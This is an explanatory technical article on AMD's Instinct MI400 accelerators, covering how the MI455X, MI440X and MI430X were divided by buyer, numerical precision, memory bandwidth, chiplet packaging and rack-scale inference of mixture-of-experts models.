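# AMD's Instinct MI400 accelerators: the January 2026 division into MI455X, MI440X and MI430X

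## What AMD announced in January 2026

The Instinct MI400 series is a family of data-center accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, from the American chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). On 5 January 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, presented it at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas, as three products for different buyers. The MI455X was for companies that train and serve the largest AI models, and 72 of them would fill a rack that AMD calls Helios. The MI440X was for businesses that want to run AI in their own data centers, and would come in a server holding eight. The MI430X was for scientific supercomputers and "sovereign AI", meaning AI computing that a state or its institutions control under their own law.

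In its press release that day, AMD (2026) called this the "full" MI400 portfolio. Su described it slightly differently on stage, according to Rev's transcript *AMD at CES 2026*, matching three products to four markets: "cloud, enterprise, supercomputing and sovereign AI". For the cloud, Su offered the whole Helios rack rather than the chip inside it, for "hyperscale" training, meaning training at the scale of the largest cloud companies. For enterprise, Su stressed how easily an MI440X server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, an older name the industry still uses for these chips) would fit into an existing data center. The MI430X was for both supercomputing and sovereign AI, for work "where extreme accuracy matters the most".

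According to Reuters' *AMD shows off new higher performing AI chip at CES event* (2026), the MI440X would suit businesses whose infrastructure was not designed for AI clusters. King's Bloomberg article, *AMD unveils new chip for corporate data centers, talks up demand*, pointed to smaller corporate sites where customers can keep data in their own facilities. A company could have either reason to buy without the other. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* describes the machines most fully. The MI440X server was a standard rack-mounted box with one of AMD's forthcoming "Venice" CPUs, and the MI430X was to work beside "Venice-X", a version of that CPU with more cache.

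In AMD's January description, the MI455X and MI440X differ mainly in the size of the system and the kind of building it needs. The MI430X differs from both in the arithmetic it does well. "Sovereign" refers to who controls the machine, which doesn't depend on high-accuracy arithmetic, so a government that only wanted a chatbot under its own law might do just as well with an MI455X or MI440X.

### Accelerators, memory and racks

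A CPU runs varied instructions quickly. An accelerator has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that do the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits AI because a neural network is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that the computer repeatedly multiplies with its input.

Training finds a model's numerical parameters. The system runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference uses the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Su told the CES audience that the computing needed to train leading models had grown more than fourfold every year for a decade, and that the number of tokens produced in inference had grown a hundredfold in two years. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI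 and a guest in the keynote, added that inference places two different demands on hardware. A person waiting for an answer needs a fast reply, whereas software agents working in the background need a high total output, and the speed of any one agent matters less.

The same kind of chip also runs scientific simulations, such as models of how a reactor or the atmosphere changes over time. Small rounding errors can build up over millions of time steps, so simulations often store each number in 64 bits (FP64), while AI can often use 8 or even 4 (FP8, FP4). Operations on fewer bits take less computing power but are less exact.

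Chip companies advertise speed as peak FLOPS, the most floating-point operations per second that the hardware could do in theory. They calculate it by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can finish per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. For the MI350X, a chip of the previous generation, AMD lists 1,024 matrix cores, a top clock speed of 2.2 gigahertz and a peak of 4.6 petaFLOPS (4.6 × 10^15 operations per second) at 8 bits. Those figures are consistent with each core finishing 2,048 operations per tick. At 4 bits, the listed peak doubles to 9.2 petaFLOPS.

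Real programs fall short of the peak because some units are always waiting for data. AMD acknowledges this in a footnote about its laptop chips in the CES release, which describes the peak as a maximum for "an optimal scenario" that "may not be typical". Rack figures have the same limitation. On its CES page, AMD gave 2.9 exaFLOPS (2.9 × 10^18) for a Helios rack, which is 72 times the 40 petaFLOPS it projected for one chip at 4 bits. A footnote on that page dates the underlying engineering projections to 10 November 2025. In the press release, AMD rounded the figure up to "3 AI exaflops" and did not state the numerical precision. El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that AMD (2025) described as the most powerful in the world, is rated at 1.8 exaFLOPS, but on a measured 64-bit test, so the figures do not show that one Helios rack is faster.

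Memory, rather than arithmetic, often limits an accelerator's performance, because the accelerator can only multiply numbers that have reached it. A large model's parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the compute chips. Capacity determines how large a model fits there, and bandwidth determines how fast the numbers arrive. On slides from November 2025, AMD projected 432 gigabytes (GB) of HBM4, 19.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 20 petaFLOPS at 8 bits for the MI400 generation. TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026* is based on those slides.

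A model with 400 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 400 GB, which just fits on one chip. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 400 GB, which takes about 20 milliseconds. It also has to perform about two operations per parameter, or 0.8 trillion in total, which takes 0.04 milliseconds at peak speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets about 50 tokens a second however fast those units are.

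Operators get around this by processing many requests together, since one pass over the weights can serve them all. In this example, it would take about 500 simultaneous requests before arithmetic became the limit. But each request also needs its own memory to hold the text so far, and the remaining 32 GB comes to only 64 MB per request, far too little for a long conversation. More memory therefore lets the chip use more of its existing arithmetic capacity, as well as hold larger models. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which changes these numbers considerably, though all the weights still have to fit somewhere. Training needs even more memory because the system has to store the corrections as well as the parameters.

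When a model is too large for one chip, several chips have to share it, and the links between them matter. Su went through the levels of hardware on stage, from chip to cluster, with the hardware at hand. The MI455X combines 12 smaller chips, or chiplets, with 320 billion transistors in total, and its memory is in the same package. Four MI455Xs share a liquid-cooled tray with one Venice CPU and some networking chips, and 18 of these trays hold the 72 accelerators of a Helios rack. Fast links, which AMD (2025) calls "scale-up" links, connect the 72 so that they work as a single unit. "Scale-out" links then join racks into a cluster, which can contain thousands of racks.

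An eight-GPU server is much smaller, a single chassis that fits in an ordinary rack. Its eight accelerators exchange data quickly, but a model too big for them has to be split across several servers connected by a slower network. Supercomputers use their own cabinets. The American machine Discovery will put its MI430Xs into a platform from the computer maker HPE, and the French Alice Recoque will use one from Eviden.

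### From June 2025 to February 2026

AMD revealed the three products at different times. When Su gave the first details of the MI400 series in June 2025, it was a single family with 432 GB of memory, intended for a double-wide rack, according to CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs*.

AMD named its scientific chip, the MI430X, before the other two. On 27 October 2025 AMD (2025) and the US Department of Energy announced Discovery, a supercomputer for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and with it the MI430X, "engineered specifically for sovereign AI and scientific computing". AMD had therefore paired those two uses before it divided the MI400 series into three. The laboratory expected delivery of Discovery in 2028 and the first users in 2029.

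AMD added the MI455X on 11 November, at its Financial Analyst Day in New York. It described the MI455X as a product for AI training and inference in Helios racks, and the MI430X as one for a mix of sovereign AI and scientific work. AMD's slides labelled the MI455X "Training/Inference" and the MI430X "HPC" (high-performance computing, meaning large simulations). AMD had not yet announced an enterprise chip, and HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI450 Is Coming In 2026 To Challenge NVIDIA's Vera Rubin* also mentions only these two parts.

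AMD's naming was inconsistent at this stage. In its press release, AMD (2025) promised Helios systems with "MI450 Series" chips from the third quarter of 2026, but in a footnote to the same sentence it named the rack's chip as the MI455X. According to the footnote, AMD calculated its claimed lead in memory from projected specifications, since neither the Helios rack nor the competing Nvidia rack had shipped.

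On 19 November AMD said the MI430X would have 432 GB of memory and 19.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the same figures its slides gave for the AI chip. It also promised "true hardware-based FP64", meaning 64-bit arithmetic in dedicated circuits, but gave no performance figure for it.

Only the MI440X was new at CES. In its release, AMD called the MI440X the "latest addition" and the MI430X "recently announced". Su held up an MI455X in public for the first time, which probably helped make the whole family look new. Nvidia, which sells far more AI chips than AMD, unveiled its competing Vera Rubin platform the same day, as noted in The Decoder's *AMD unveils AI accelerators and laptop chips at CES 2026*.

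On 3 February 2026, AMD reported its results for 2025. The written release (AMD, 2026) mentions the MI440X "for enterprise AI" and a German supercomputer, Herder, that will use the MI430X. Su described the full division to investors that afternoon. According to Statementdog's bilingual transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, she assigned the MI455X and Helios to "AI superclusters", the MI430X to "HPC and sovereign AI" and the MI440X to enterprise customers who want a compact eight-GPU system. Two days later, the research firm Futurum repeated this division almost word for word in *AMD Q4 FY 2025* (2026).

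In her prepared remarks, Su cited OpenAI's agreement to deploy 6 gigawatts of Instinct chips over several generations, and HPE's and Lenovo's plans to sell Helios racks. For the MI430X, she cited new supercomputers in France and Germany. She named no customer or server maker for the MI440X. That is weak evidence about demand, since the product was only a month old, but in February AMD's own description was still the only support for the enterprise part of the three-way division.

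### How the MI350 generation differed

The previous generation, the MI350 series of June 2025, also had two main members, but AMD divided them differently. The MI350X and MI355X shared a common platform, according to TechRadar's *AMD unveils puzzling new MI355X AI GPU*, and the MI355X was the faster, liquid-cooled version for large installations. AMD's product page offers the MI350X for both AI and HPC. Buyers in 2025 chose mostly by how much speed they needed and how much heat their building could remove, and the same basic design covered low-precision AI and high-precision simulation.

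AMD's plans for Oak Ridge illustrate the change. In the October announcement, AMD assigned the MI355X to Lux, an AI system due in early 2026 for research on energy, materials and medicine. It assigned the specialized MI430X to Discovery, the laboratory's larger machine for both simulation and AI.

AMD had already made a separate part for supercomputers, the MI300A used in El Capitan, which combines CPU and GPU cores in one package. Its sibling, the MI300X, is only a GPU. According to Tom's Hardware, the new step in 2026 was to give members of one family different subsets of the architecture's arithmetic circuits, so that chips for AI buyers would not devote silicon and power to 64-bit hardware that would sit unused. Su credited AMD's chiplet construction, which lets the company combine different compute chips with the same surrounding components, and called the approach unique to AMD.

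### The three products on paper

AMD had published the following about the three accelerators by the end of January 2026, when none of them was on sale. The peak figures for the MI455X are those AMD gave for the "MI450 Series".

| | MI455X | MI440X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended buyer | Operators of very large AI installations | Enterprises running AI on-premises | Supercomputing centers, sovereign AI programs |
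| System | Helios rack, 72 accelerators | Server, 8 accelerators | Supercomputer or sovereign AI platform |
| Announced | 11 November 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 27 October 2025 |
| Memory | 432 GB HBM4 | Not published | 432 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.6 TB/s | Not published | 19.6 TB/s |
| Peak FP4 | 40 petaFLOPS | Not published | Not published |
| Peak FP8 | 20 petaFLOPS | Not published | Not published |
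| Peak FP64 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The last row is awkward for AMD because high-precision arithmetic was the main technical reason for the MI430X, yet in January outsiders could not tell from published figures how much more of it the MI430X offered than the MI455X and MI440X. The MI430X and MI455X had the same memory specifications.

AMD disclosed little about the MI440X, and accounts differed on which chip it resembled. AMD wrote that it "builds on" the MI430X, Reuters called it a version of an earlier chip, and Tom's Hardware grouped it with the MI455X as a design for low-precision work. AMD's phrase may only be a transition between two paragraphs, and the grouping with the MI455X makes more sense for a chip whose stated uses are training, fine-tuning and inference.

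The line-up changed later in 2026. AMD's July launch release, *AAI 2026* (2026), lists only the MI455X and the MI430X in the family. In November AMD added an MI450X with less memory.

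## Numerical precision and the design of the chips

In July 2026 AMD published the missing FP64 figures, projecting 288 teraFLOPS (288 × 10^12 operations per second) for the MI430X and listing 5 for the MI455X. The two chips have the same memory and the same number of processor blocks, so the difference comes from the arithmetic circuits.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like scientific notation in binary. For example, −6.5 is −1.101 × 2^2, where the binary digits 1.101 stand for 1 + 1/2 + 1/8, or 1.625, and four times that is 6.5. The computer stores one bit for the minus sign, a few bits for the exponent, and the digits 101 as the fraction. It can leave out the leading 1 because all but the very smallest numbers start with 1. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps within it.

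| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Counting by ones stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1, 11, 52 | about 1.8 × 10^308 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 16,777,216 |
| FP8, finer version | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP8, wider version | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 8 |
| FP4 | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 |

FP64 keeps about 16 decimal digits and FP32 about 7. FP4's four bits allow only 16 patterns, which represent 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 (zero has two patterns). The finer version of FP8 can represent −6.5 exactly, but FP4 rounds it to −6.

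The last column of the table gives the result when a program starts at zero and keeps adding 1. FP32 has 24 significant bits, including a leading 1 that is not stored, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216. The next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result exactly halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties rounds to the one whose last stored bit is 0, which is 16,777,216. The total therefore stays the same however many more times the program adds 1, and no error message appears. FP64 has the same flaw, but a computer adding a billion times a second would take about 104 days to reach it.

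### Four-bit numbers with a shared scale

FP4 on its own would be nearly useless, since most of a model's parameters are small fractions that would round to zero. MXFP4, the format AMD quotes for its peak figures, avoids this by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared 8-bit scale, a power of two by which the chip multiplies every number in the block. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 213 GB instead of 400 GB at 8 bits.

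If a block contains 0.09, −0.042, 0.011 and 0.003, and 0.09 is its largest number, a suitable scale is 1/64. Dividing by the scale gives 5.76, −2.69, 0.70 and 0.19, which round to the FP4 values 6, −3, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying these by the scale gives about 0.094, −0.047, 0.008 and 0. The largest number stays close to its original value, but the smallest becomes zero because the whole block shares one scale.

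Smaller blocks reduce this problem because one unusually large number then affects fewer neighbours. The MI355X allows only blocks of 32, according to SemiAnalysis. CDNA 5, the architecture of the MI400 family, adds blocks of 16 and a "fractional" scale that need not be a power of two, according to AMD's white paper. If the largest number in the example were 0.12, dividing by 1/64 would give 7.68, which FP4 would have to reduce to 6, an error of 22%. A scale of 1/50 would give exactly 6. xpu.pub's *Ain’t Too Proud* predicts that these changes will make models more accurate after conversion to 4 bits, and notes that they bring AMD into line with Nvidia. AMD says they also make training in FP4 practical.

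### Why AI tolerates rounding

heise's *Back to basics* gives the usual explanation, which is that an AI model's results are only approximations anyway. But a weather forecast is an approximation too, so there must be more to it.

One difference is the number of steps over which errors build up. To produce a token, a language model passes numbers through perhaps a hundred layers and then chooses among candidate words by their scores. A small error in the scores doesn't change the choice unless two candidates are nearly tied. Within each layer, the chip adds up thousands of products, and their rounding errors partly cancel because some are positive and others negative. If the errors are independent, the total error over 10,000 terms is only about 100 times the error in a single term. The matrix circuits also usually keep the running total in a wider format such as FP32, so the sum does not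 get stuck the way a count in FP4 would.

The parameters are also inexact, because training reaches them through many small, noisy adjustments, and a slightly different set would usually work about as well. Developers can also include the rounding in training, so that the model learns to work with it. Training needs more precision than inference because each adjustment is tiny compared with the parameter it changes, and a coarse format can round it away, like the 1 added to 16,777,216. Developers therefore often keep a more precise copy of the parameters during training, though FP32 is normally enough for that.

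Errors have far longer to build up in a simulation, because each step starts from the previous result. In FP32, a simulated clock that advances half a microsecond per step would stop at 16 seconds, where neighbouring numbers are almost two microseconds apart, so each step is rounded away. Simulations also often subtract two large, nearly equal quantities, such as the energies of two arrangements of atoms. In FP32, 100,000.01 minus 100,000 comes out as about 0.0078 instead of 0.01. FP64 gets both cases right to many digits. Not every simulation needs FP64 throughout, and some molecular dynamics programs calculate individual forces in FP32 and keep only sensitive totals in FP64. FP64 does not correct a poor physical model, but it removes one source of error that is hard to spot because a wrong result can look plausible.

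### The case for separate chips

The argument for dividing the family is that the circuits for each number format take up area and power, and that AI buyers rarely use FP64. If both claims are true, an AI company gets more useful work per watt and per dollar from a chip with little FP64 hardware, while a laboratory gets more from a chip with a lot of it.

An FP64 multiplier needs much more chip area than an FP4 multiplier. A simple binary multiplier forms one small product for every pair of digits, so multiplying two FP64 numbers with 53 significant bits each takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 products. Multiplying two FP4 numbers, with two significant bits each, takes four. The difference in area between real circuits is smaller, because they also need adders, registers and wiring. Designers can reuse parts of a large multiplier for small numbers, but this can waste power. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026*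 (2026) covers a talk on the MI355X that the AMD engineer Ramasamy Adaikkalavan gave at a chip-design conference in February 2026. Separate circuits for every format would have taken up too much area, and one shared set would have wasted power, so AMD considered each arithmetic part individually and shared only those where the power penalty was acceptable.

Most of the evidence that AI buyers don't use FP64 is indirect and comes from what chip companies have been willing to cut. According to heise's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*, AMD had already halved FP64 throughput in the matrix units of the MI350 generation because AI applications do not use the format, and Nvidia had been giving it lower priority for some time. These companies know what their largest customers run and would lose a lot of sales if they were wrong.

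Unused circuits affect a chip's cost more clearly than its power use. AMD has to pay for the silicon they occupy, but they need not draw much power, since designers can stop the clock signal that drives them. They still leak some power, and moving data across a larger chip takes more energy. The energy used to move data is growing, because wiring accounted for a larger share of switching power in the MI355X than in earlier generations, according to Tom's Hardware.

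AMD has to weigh these savings against the cost of another design. It has to lay out the extra chip, pay for the masks that print it, test it with the rest of the package and support it in software. Scientific chips sell in small numbers, so these costs are spread over few units. Advanced production capacity is also scarce, and every wafer AMD uses for the MI430X could have gone to the MI455X.

AMD gives no unit sales or average price for any Instinct chip (Peddie, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, 2026), so outsiders can only roughly estimate whether a second design saves money. If, purely for illustration, the second design cost $200 million and leaving out FP64 saved $200 on each AI accelerator, AMD would break even at a million AI accelerators. OpenAI's agreement for 6 gigawatts is on that scale. *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (ServeTheHome, 2026) puts a Helios rack at upwards of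 245 kilowatts, so 6 gigawatts would power at most about 1.8 million accelerators, though the agreement covers several generations and not all the accelerators will be this chip. If AMD instead had to recover the design cost from 20,000 scientific chips alone, it would need $10,000 from each.

The economic case for separate chips depends mainly on how many MI455Xs AMD sells. If AI sales were small, one hybrid chip would probably be cheaper. At a million or more, even a small saving per chip can cover the cost of a scientific version that would struggle to recover it through its own sales. AMD could also have dropped most FP64 hardware and left scientists to emulate 64-bit arithmetic in software, but its own researchers argue that this suits only some calculations.

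At the July launch, AMD (2026) argued more broadly that AI infrastructure was becoming "increasingly specialized" and needed "purpose-built" products. This describes the buyers but doesn't establish whether two chips serve them more cheaply than one.

### The published peaks

The MI355X is a useful baseline because AMD sold it for both scientific computing and AI. AMD lists it at 78.6 teraFLOPS in FP64, and xpu.pub gives its FP4 peak as 10.1 petaFLOPS.

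| | MI355X | MI455X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 | 10.1 petaFLOPS | 40.3 petaFLOPS | 9.2 petaFLOPS |
| Peak FP64 | 78.6 teraFLOPS | 5 teraFLOPS | 288 teraFLOPS |
| FP4 relative to MI355X | 1 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| FP64 relative to MI355X | 1 | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| FP4 peak divided by FP64 peak | about 130 | about 8,000 | 32 |

The MI455X has 4.4 times the FP4 peak of the MI430X but only about 1/58 of its FP64 peak. The MI430X is still a reasonable AI chip, roughly level with its predecessor, whereas the MI455X has only a sixteenth of that predecessor's FP64 speed. Reaching an exaFLOPS of FP64 on paper would take about 3,500 MI430Xs or 200,000 MI455Xs.

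The MI455X figures come from AMD's specification of a chip it has launched, but the 288 teraFLOPS figure is an engineering projection, dated July 2026, for a chip AMD expects to deliver in 2027. In May, AMD (2026) had projected only "more than 200" teraFLOPS.

The peaks also give some idea of how the two designs differ inside. Each has up to 256 work group processors (WGPs), the blocks that hold the arithmetic units. *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) reports that a WGP in that chip can finish 512 FP32 operations or 65,536 FP4 operations per clock tick. At 2.4 gigahertz, these rates give the published peaks, and the FP64 peak works out to just 8 operations per tick per WGP.

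AMD has not published a clock speed for the MI430X. If it is 2.2 gigahertz, the chip's peak rates work out to 512 FP64 operations and 16,384 FP4 operations per WGP per clock cycle, both powers of two. The FP64 rate would then equal the MI455X's FP32 rate. A change to AMD's compiler is consistent with this. On 11 June an AMD engineer, Mekhanoshin (2026), in *[AMDGPU] Add FeatureFullRate64Ops to gfx1251*, added a setting for "full rate" 64-bit operations to the MI430X, under its internal name gfx1251. The FP4 rate would be the same as in the MI350 generation, and the MI350X, which runs at 2.2 gigahertz, has the same FP4 peak of 9.2 petaFLOPS.

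On these assumptions, each WGP in the MI430X performs 504 more FP64 operations per clock cycle than one in the MI455X and 49,152 fewer FP4 operations, a loss of about a hundred FP4 operations for each FP64 operation gained. This ratio is only a rough measure of the trade-off in this generation, because AMD has not published the area of either compute chip, and the MI430X's may be larger or smaller.

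AMD has not shown how much of the MI455X's fourfold FP4 gain comes from giving up FP64. The MI455X has 72% more transistors than the MI355X, by ServeTheHome's count, and uses a newer manufacturing process. AMD says peak rates rose up to twofold in most formats and fourfold in MXFP4 and MXFP8. The extra transistors and newer process are enough to explain the general doubling. The further doubling in the AI formats may come partly from using the area that FP64 used to occupy.

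Measured speeds are closer together than the theoretical peaks. In August, AMD reported that the MI455X reached 20 petaFLOPS of FP4 in the company's own test, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is half the chip's theoretical peak of 40.3 petaFLOPS and 3.3 times the MI355X's result. No comparable measurement exists for the MI430X.

Memory bandwidth also narrows the FP64 gap, and closes it for some programs. Both chips can read 23.3 terabytes per second, up from the 19.6 AMD projected before the launch. The MI430X has to perform about 12 operations on every byte it reads to keep its FP64 units busy. Multiplying large, dense matrices easily exceeds that. A program that performs one operation per byte would get at most 23 teraFLOPS from the MI430X and 5 from the MI455X, a ratio of under 5 rather than 58. Multiplying a sparse matrix, one that is mostly zeros,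 by a list of numbers is common in engineering and takes about two operations for every 12 bytes. Both chips would reach at most about 4 teraFLOPS on this task, so the extra FP64 hardware would not help. Real programs mix these kinds of work, so the MI430X's advantage depends heavily on what a laboratory runs.

### Chiplets and packaging

The MI455X has 12 chiplets. Eight are compute dies (a die is a single piece of silicon), which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on its 2-nanometer process. The other four use an older 3-nanometer process. Two of these, which are larger than the compute dies, hold the cache, the memory controllers and the network that connects everything inside the package, and the other two handle the links to other chips. The nanometer figures name generations of manufacturing and no longer measure any particular part of a transistor.

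AMD stacks four compute dies on top of each cache die, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. It attaches them with hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper contacts without solder, so it fits many more connections in the same space. TSMC's CoWoS-L technique then connects the two stacks to each other, to the link dies and to 12 stacks of HBM4. For 12 years AMD had used an older version, CoWoS-S, which places everything on one large sheet of silicon. That sheet had to be as big as all the dies together, which ran into the limit of what a chip-printing machine can expose at once. CoWoS-L instead uses small silicon bridges, placed only where two dies meet.

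According to ServeTheHome, building a chip from small dies means that a flaw ruins less silicon and that AMD can reserve the most expensive process for the parts that benefit most. But a bad bond can ruin a package full of good dies. Each compute die has 34 WGPs, of which AMD uses 32, so a die with one or two defective WGPs can still be sold.

AMD can change the arithmetic by replacing only the compute dies, which makes the family easier to divide. The cache dies, memory and packaging could stay the same, which would avoid much of the cost of a second design. Lisa Su pointed to this advantage at CES.

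### Which silicon the products share

Accounts differ on how far AMD has specialised the silicon for each model. The "different subsets" of CDNA 5 that Tom's Hardware described in January could mean separate silicon or one design with some circuits switched off. In May heise wrote that AMD would have to make separate compute dies for the MI430X, with processing units and data paths designed for 64-bit values and fewer AI units than in the MI455X. In November Peddie wrote that chip designers could read the MI455X, the MI450X and the MI430X as "one die family with three memory dressings".

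That reading fits the MI450X, which has the MI455X's core compute and less memory, but not the MI430X. The MI430X has the same 432 GB of memory as the MI455X and differs in its arithmetic, as the FP64 and FP4 figures in Peddie's own article show. "One die family" may mean only that the designs are related, in which case there is little to disagree about.

LLVM, an open-source compiler project that AMD uses to translate programs into instructions for its chips, gives better evidence because its code must specify what each chip can do. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* identifies the MI455X as gfx1250 and the MI430X as gfx1251, and finds FP64 matrix instructions only in gfx1251. This is consistent with AMD's specification, in which the MI455X is no faster at FP64 matrix work than at ordinary FP64 arithmetic. In LLVM's code, gfx1251 inherits the features of gfx1250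 and adds matrix instructions of its own. The LLVM manual places both in one sub-architecture and lists a generic target for the pair. Much the same software can run on both.

A separate name in a compiler does not prove that the silicon is different, because AMD could in principle make one die with both sets of circuits and disable part of it in each product. But then every chip would contain the unused hardware that the division is supposed to remove, and ServeTheHome describes the MI455X as "fully-enabled". A picture caption on AMD's MI430X page does assign one die to the MI430X, MI440X and MI455X, though the picture is more likely a stock illustration than a technical disclosure.

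The MI430X most likely has its own compute dies on top of the same cache dies as the MI455X, with the same memory. This fits the two chips' identical memory capacity, bandwidth and number of WGPs. Whether they also share the dies for outside links is less certain, because AMD plans to connect MI430Xs in a traditional mesh rather than in Helios racks. AMD's CDNA 5 white paper covers only the MI455X, so it does not settle the matter.

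The MI440X's design is the hardest to determine because AMD has published no arithmetic figures for it. Chips and Cheese found only two new accelerators in LLVM shortly before the July launch, and Tom's Hardware describes the MI440X as a low-precision chip, so it is most likely based on the MI455X's compute dies. If so, numerical precision separates the MI430X from the other two but does not explain why AMD would sell the MI440X and MI455X as different products.

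## Rack-scale computing and the MI455X

In rack-scale computing, scale-up links join all the accelerators in a rack into one group, called a scale-up domain. No exact speed defines a scale-up domain, but its GPUs must be able to exchange data many times per token without spending most of their time waiting. In Helios, each GPU can send 1.8 terabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 0.2 or 0.3 terabytes per second to GPUs in other racks.

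Cozma and colleagues note that AMD's MI355X systems had eight GPUs in a domain, while Helios has 72. AMD says it designed the MI455X specifically for Helios. It planned the MI440X for eight-GPU servers, so if the two chips use the same compute dies, domain size is the main technical difference between them.

### How GPUs share a model

In October 2026, AMD tested the MI455X with DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 356 GB in MXFP4. The whole model would fit in the 432 GB of memory on a single MI455X, so the reason to spread it over many GPUs is speed.

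An operator can divide the model by layers, with the first few on one GPU and the next few on another. Each GPU passes on only a short list of numbers per token (7,168 in R1, or about 14 KB at 16 bits each). This needs little bandwidth and lets the GPUs work on different tokens at the same time. But each token has to go through all 61 layers in turn, so users don't get faster replies.

To speed up a single reply, the GPUs have to share the work within each layer. In tensor parallelism, eight GPUs each hold an eighth of every large matrix, so reading the weights takes an eighth of the time. Each GPU then computes only part of the result, so the GPUs have to exchange and add their parts before continuing, usually twice per layer, or 122 times per token in R1. With more GPUs, each does less of the multiplication, and the exchanges take up more of the time.

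R1 also allows a third approach, because it is a "mixture of experts", like many recent large models. In 58 of its layers, most of the parameters belong to 256 small networks called experts, and each token uses only eight of them. An operator can put different experts on different GPUs. A token then passes through the layer as follows:

1. The GPU handling the user's request relates the new token to the earlier text and chooses eight experts.
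2. It sends the token's 7,168 numbers to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. Those GPUs process the token along with other users' tokens that need the same experts.
4. They send back their results, and the original GPU adds them up and starts the next layer.

If the GPUs use one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, each layer moves about 172 KB per token, and the 58 layers together move about 10 MB. The 116 transfers, two per layer, must happen one after another because each layer uses the previous one's result.

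### One domain of 72 or nine servers of eight

Each GPU holds 32 experts from every layer when R1 runs on a single eight-GPU server, but only four when it runs across 64 GPUs, according to Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis of AMD's hardware and software. In MXFP4, this reduces the memory the experts take up on each GPU from about 43 GB to 5 GB. That leaves more memory for the text of users' conversations, so each GPU can handle more requests at once.

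It also saves time. When a hundred or more tokens are in progress, nearly every expert has at least one to process, so each GPU has to read all its experts to produce the next token for each user. At the MI455X's 23.3 terabytes per second, reading 43 GB takes about 1.9 milliseconds, and reading 5 GB takes about 0.2. The difference is about a third of the time available per token for someone receiving 200 tokens a second, but only about 2% for a background job that produces a token every 80 milliseconds.

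Nine eight-GPU servers could also spread the experts over 72 GPUs, but most of the exchanges would cross the slower network between servers. At the 21,333 tokens per second per GPU that AMD measured in October, each GPU would send about 213 GB of expert traffic per second, or 12% of what a Helios GPU can send within its rack. If tokens were assigned to experts at random, eight-ninths of that traffic, or about 190 GB per second, would leave the server. Two of AMD's newest network cards can together carry 200 GB per second.

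Software can reduce traffic between servers by sending only one copy of a token to each server and passing it on from there. DeepSeek also designed the model so that each token's experts are on at most four servers. Spreading a model over many servers is therefore possible, but it leaves little spare bandwidth and adds delay. It is simpler to put a full copy of the model on each server and give each copy different requests, which needs almost no traffic between servers.

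Published test results suggest that the size of the domain matters more when replies have a deadline. MLPerf is a set of standard speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists version 6.1 results for one generation of Nvidia chips in 72-GPU racks (GB300) and eight-GPU servers (B300). One test uses Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text. In the offline version, where all requests are available from the start and replies have no deadline, the rack handled 18.1 samples per second per GPU and the server 16.5, a difference of 10%. In the interactive version, which has a limit of 1.5 seconds, the rack handled 4.8 samples per second per GPU and the server 1.6. The two systems also differed in software and tuning, so the size of the domain may not account for the whole threefold gap.

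Shan and colleagues cite a more controlled comparison, also from Nvidia, on racks of an earlier generation. Spreading a DeepSeek model's experts over 16 or 32 GPUs instead of four or eight raised output per GPU by up to 2.28 times. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* likewise attributes part of its racks' efficiency to the larger scale-up domain.

AMD's comparison of the MI455X with the MI355X shows a similar pattern. In its July keynote slides, AMD (2026) gave gains of 4, 15 and 34 times in tokens per GPU, and according to xpu.pub the largest gains came at the highest speeds per user. The R1 example may explain why. Each MI355X reads 8 terabytes per second, so an eight-GPU server needs 5.4 milliseconds to read R1's experts, about 23 times as long as 64 GPUs in Helios. When users can wait and the chips process large batches, arithmetic speed matters more, and the MI455X's FP4 peak is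 four times the MI355X's. AMD used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and combined measurements with calculations, so the R1 example matches its results only roughly.

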